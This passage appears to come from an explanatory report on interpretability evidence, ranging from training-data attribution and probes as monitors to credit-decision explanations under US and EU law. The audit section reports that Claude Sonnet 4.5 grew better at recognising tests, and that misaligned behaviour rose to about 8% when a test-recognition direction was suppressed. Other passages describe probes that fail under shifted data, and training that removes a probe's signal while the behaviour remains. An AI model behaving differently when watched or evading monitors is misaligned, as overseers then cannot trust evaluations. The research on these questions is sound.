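Fine-tuning raised the rate by 25 percentage points, and leaving out the goodwill conversations lowered it by 17 points more than leaving out random ones. The company should repeat each training run several times, because the random order of the data can also affect the result. If the rate had stayed at 30% without the goodwill conversations, they could still have contributed, since the model might have learned the same thing from other conversations.

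The company may also be able to use much less data. *Concept Influence*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes fine-tuning a model on the 5% of a public dataset that a filter ranked as safest. This model was as capable as one trained on the whole dataset and scored substantially lower for harmful behaviour.

A deployer that receives a new version from a supplier can send the same prompts to both versions before the supplier withdraws the old one. It should keep its own instructions and settings the same, and test each prompt edit on both. In the OLMo 2 case, a deployer could have tested harmful requests with and without a word limit and found that only the new version complied when there was a limit. That would have been enough to design a safeguard, such as checking each request with the formatting instructions removed.

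The deployer could not have learned from these tests that badly labelled preference pairs were responsible. A supplier may change the data, the training method and its own hidden instructions in one release, and the deployer can't separate their effects from the outputs alone. If the developer publishes intermediate versions, as OLMo's did, a deployer can find out which stage of training introduced the behaviour. If the data is also public, the deployer can search it for suspicious examples, but confirming that they contributed to the behaviour still requires retraining the model.

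A supplier that blames a behaviour on particular training examples should be able to report what happened when it retrained the model without them, and what happened when it instead left out a random group of the same size. Even the supplier will rarely have run this test on data from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, because it would have to repeat the whole stage.

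## When is a correlation enough, and when is a cause needed?

Retraining a model to confirm what caused a behaviour is expensive, and some deployers don't need to know the cause. An insurer can use the pneumonia model to forecast deaths without knowing why asthmatics survive. A company that wants to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar requests may be able to do so from a correlation.

### Predicting what a model will do with new inputs

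In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up in order, so "(())" is correct and "))((" is not. Every training string satisfied both rules or broke both, so a model could learn either rule and judge every training string correctly. All 270 models scored at least 99% on ordinary test strings.

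The researchers then tried 1,000 strings like "))((", which satisfy only the counting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. A deployer who had seen only the ordinary test results could not have told these models apart.

Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its internals, using only ordinary strings. They looked at attention heads, which control how much a model draws on each earlier symbol. Some heads consistently distinguished points in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other points. A single such point breaks the nesting rule, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model has learned that rule.

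The suggestion was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

At first, a simpler predictor based on the number of layers and the training settings did better, predicting a model's rule with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the predictor based on heads. But when the researchers tested both on models with an unfamiliar combination of layer count and settings, the simpler predictor fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the other fell only to 0.73.

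To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with one type of head became worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected if that type helped to apply the nesting rule. Models with another type became better at rejecting them, which showed that this type interfered with the rule even though it tended to appear in models that followed it.

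This result doesn't apply straightforwardly to the heads used to make the predictions. The researchers had sorted the heads in this test by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted them by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which is all a forecaster would have, disabling attention tended to reduce accuracy for both types.

A second experiment shows more clearly that a signal can predict without causing. It used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. A type of attention head again predicted which rule a model followed on new sentences, and disabling those heads made almost no difference. But the prediction was weaker. About 76% of the models with the head followed the predicted rule, compared with roughly 67% of all the models, as the reported figures imply.

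Li and colleagues compare their approach with genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. An anaesthetist could use that link to anticipate that a patient may need a different dose, even though dyeing the patient's hair would not change the dose needed. Experiments in genetics can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive tend to be ones in which that response is defective. A researcher could then mistake an effect of the defect for an effect of the edited gene.

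The comparison is a fair defence of correlations that have a stable source. An anaesthetist can use hair colour because inheritance keeps it linked to the patient's response, whether or not anyone understands how. The comparison is less helpful to a deployer with one model, because geneticists study many people and Li and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to find their correlation. A deployer with only one model has to look for correlations across that model's inputs instead.

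### Judging a method by its results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly against waiting for a full explanation. The company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because they were disappointed with their progress. They now recommend choosing a real goal, finding a measurable task that stands in for it (a proxy task), and trying the simplest methods first.

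One example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which took researchers years to develop, did no better.

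The audit shows that a partial understanding can be enough to expose an unreliable test. It doesn't quite show that a correlation is enough, though, because subtracting a direction is an intervention. The 8% also has two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or the subtraction may have disrupted it in some other way. Only the first would be a warning about real use. Google DeepMind acknowledges that telling such cases apart is a core difficulty.

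This problem is Joshi and colleagues' main objection to the pragmatic view. They argue that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if the evidence rules out rival explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. One example, from Google DeepMind's post, is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without announcing it.

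The post recommends that researchers keep checking the proxy, for instance by testing the method on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review, broadly supports the pragmatic approach but objects that the post doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had silently stopped tracking the goal.

Nobody can rule out every rival explanation, but a deployer only needs to consider those that imply different results on the cases it will encounter. If the deployer can collect such cases, it can test its method on them without a theory of the model's internals. A causal account is more useful when the important cases are too rare or dangerous to collect, or haven't happened yet.

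Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks have weaker requirements than others. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only that a simple weighted sum of the activations separates them, while editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual variable that holds it. By their standard, monitoring a model therefore requires much weaker evidence than editing it.

### Probes as monitors

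A probe, which predicts a concept from a model's activations, adds little to the cost of running the model. Suppose the travel company trains one to detect conversations in which its assistant wrongly promises a refund. The company has 100,000 conversations a month, and 500 of them contain such a promise. The probe flags 80% of those 500 and 2% of the rest:

400 + 1,990 = 2,390 flagged conversations

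Reviewers who read all 2,390 flagged conversations will find 400 that contain a wrong promise. That is only 17%, but they would find about 12 if they read the same number of conversations at random. The company gets this benefit whether or not the assistant uses the activations that the probe reads.

Suppose the company starts selling to business travellers, who write differently, and the probe catches only 30% of the wrong promises. The reviewers see fewer bad cases, which looks like an improvement. They can discover the problem only by reading some unflagged conversations too. The rate of wrong promises among those has risen from about 1 in 1,000 to between 3 and 4 in 1,000, so a sample of a few hundred would probably miss the change.

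Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make probes more robust to this kind of distribution shift, because a probe that relies on a few readable patterns might capture the concept and ignore incidental features of the training data. Google DeepMind reports that this prediction was largely false. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), and argue that the training data did not determine which patterns should carry over. For example, if every wrong promise in the travel company's training data came from a holidaymaker, a pattern for holidays could work as well as a pattern for promises until the business travellers arrived.

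These findings count against one remedy, but they don't show that every probe fails in new conditions. In the bracket experiment, 77% of the heads that tracked the order of brackets on ordinary strings still did so on the new strings. That level of reliability might be enough for choosing which conversations to review, but not for a monitor that is the only safeguard against serious harm.

There is some evidence that causal signals are more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which internal features that caused a model's answers predicted its errors on such inputs better than features that did not. This makes sense, because a by-product can disappear while the behaviour continues, but a behaviour should change when a signal it depends on changes. However, a causal test on familiar data can be a poor guide to what happens on new data.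 In the bracket models, disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on those strings were only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effects on the new strings. Deployers therefore need to test a monitor on new data even if it uses a causal signal.

Correlation is least likely to be enough when someone tries to change the signal itself. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops flagging a behaviour, the training may remove whatever the probe was detecting but leave the behaviour in place. The probe's past accuracy was measured while nobody was trying to change its readings, so it doesn't show how accurate the probe will be after such training.

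### Four decisions and the evidence they need

The same explanation can be good enough for one decision and useless for another.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag cases for review | A correlation that holds on current cases | A probe selects conversations that may contain a wrong refund promise |
| Change a prompt or policy | The effect of that change on the model's behaviour | The company deletes the line about happy customers and compares the rates of refund promises |
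| Explain a decision to the person affected | What the model and the staff based this decision on | A lender tells an applicant that a past bankruptcy counted most against her |
| Advise that person what to change | How an action would change her circumstances, and how the model would then respond | A lender advises an applicant on whether a better-paid job would help |

A model can safely flag cases on correlational evidence only if the unflagged cases are treated no worse than before. A hospital could use the uncorrected pneumonia model to pick patients for an extra check, because asthmatics would still go to intensive care. If it sent unflagged patients home, asthmatics could die because the model rates them as low risk. A manager who describes a model as "only flagging cases" should find out what happens to the cases it doesn't flag.

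Changing a prompt calls for an experiment, as the travel company's tests showed.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An explanation for a rejected applicant can identify what counted most against her or what would have changed the result, and the two can be quite different. Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for each year in the current job, subtracts 20 points for a past bankruptcy, and requires 40 points. One applicant scores 36.

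| Factor | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Years in job | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Past bankruptcy | −20 | −1 | −19 |
| Total | 36 | 47 | −11 |

If a lender rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her bankruptcy, a counterfactual explanation could still correctly state that she would have got the loan with £4,000 more income, even though her income was already above average. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that counterfactuals can hide the factors that dominated a decision. In the worst case, applicants could blame something within their control when the decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic such as race.

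The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Regulation B, as Barocas and colleagues quoted it in 2019, requires the "actual reasons" and does not allow the lender to leave out any principal one. The lender does not have to provide a counterfactual or explain how a factor hurt the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

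Importance scores can fit this duty well. One method in the official interpretation of Regulation B is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a lender that simply adds up points, those differences equal the SHAP scores found by intervening, with all applicants as the comparison group. In the example, the main reason would be bankruptcy, followed by years in the job.

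A lender should avoid SHAP scores found by conditioning, because they can give credit to a feature that the model never received, which can't be an actual reason for its decision. The official interpretation also allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with applicants who only just passed, which could produce a different list of reasons.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another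 court asked what the company had to provide.

The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his personal data it used and how. It added that it could be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

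By saying "could", the Court offered a counterfactual as one suitable form of explanation and did not require it in every case. Importance scores can help to show which data counted, but they don't generally show what different data would have done. In the points example, anyone can work that out because the model only adds. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a more complicated model, the same SHAP score is compatible with opposite effects. A company that wants to follow the Court's suggestion should change the data and run the model again.

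Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that significantly affects them and bases it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. These systems are listed in the Act's Annex III, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises as covering areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

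Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals. Importance scores may help to identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't show what role the system played, because that also depends on how often staff follow or overrule the model's output. To measure that role, a deployer could have staff decide a sample of cases before they see the output, then count how often they change their decisions after seeing it.

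It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it, and on a plain reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. A deployer that waits for this to be settled may be unable to explain decisions it has already made.

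### Advising someone what to change

The applicant with 36 points knows that £4,000 more income would have got her the loan. She finds a job that pays £5,000 more and applies again. Her income is now worth 55 points, but her years in the job have gone back to zero, so she scores 55 + 0 − 20 = 35. If she had stayed in her old job another year and received a £2,000 rise, she would have scored 52 + 8 − 20 = 40 and got the loan.

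The counterfactual explanation was true only if every other entry on the form stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts has no reason to protect it.

The explanation also depends on how the lender compares different changes. To find the "smallest" change that would work, it has to decide how much extra income equals an extra year in a job. Lenders typically base this on how widely each feature varies in their data, so one lender might equate a year with £5,000 and another with £10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more or to wait.

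Partly following a lender's advice can hurt an applicant's chances if the model's score doesn't rise steadily as the applicant makes the change. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed five or more. Lenders also retrain their models, so correct advice may be out of date by the time someone has acted on it. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed.

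A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew more about her health, family and plans. But collecting that information would invade her privacy and give more power to a company that has no duty to act in her interest. For example, the lender could choose to tell her how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning how to get a cheaper one.

A more modest solution is to rely on the applicant's knowledge of her own life. She could describe two or three realistic plans, such as changing jobs or waiting for a rise, and the lender could run the model on the whole form as it would look after each one. This would have warned her about the new job. Lenders may resist offering this widely, because enough answers would reveal how the model works. The answers would also show only whether she would get the loan, not whether she could repay it.
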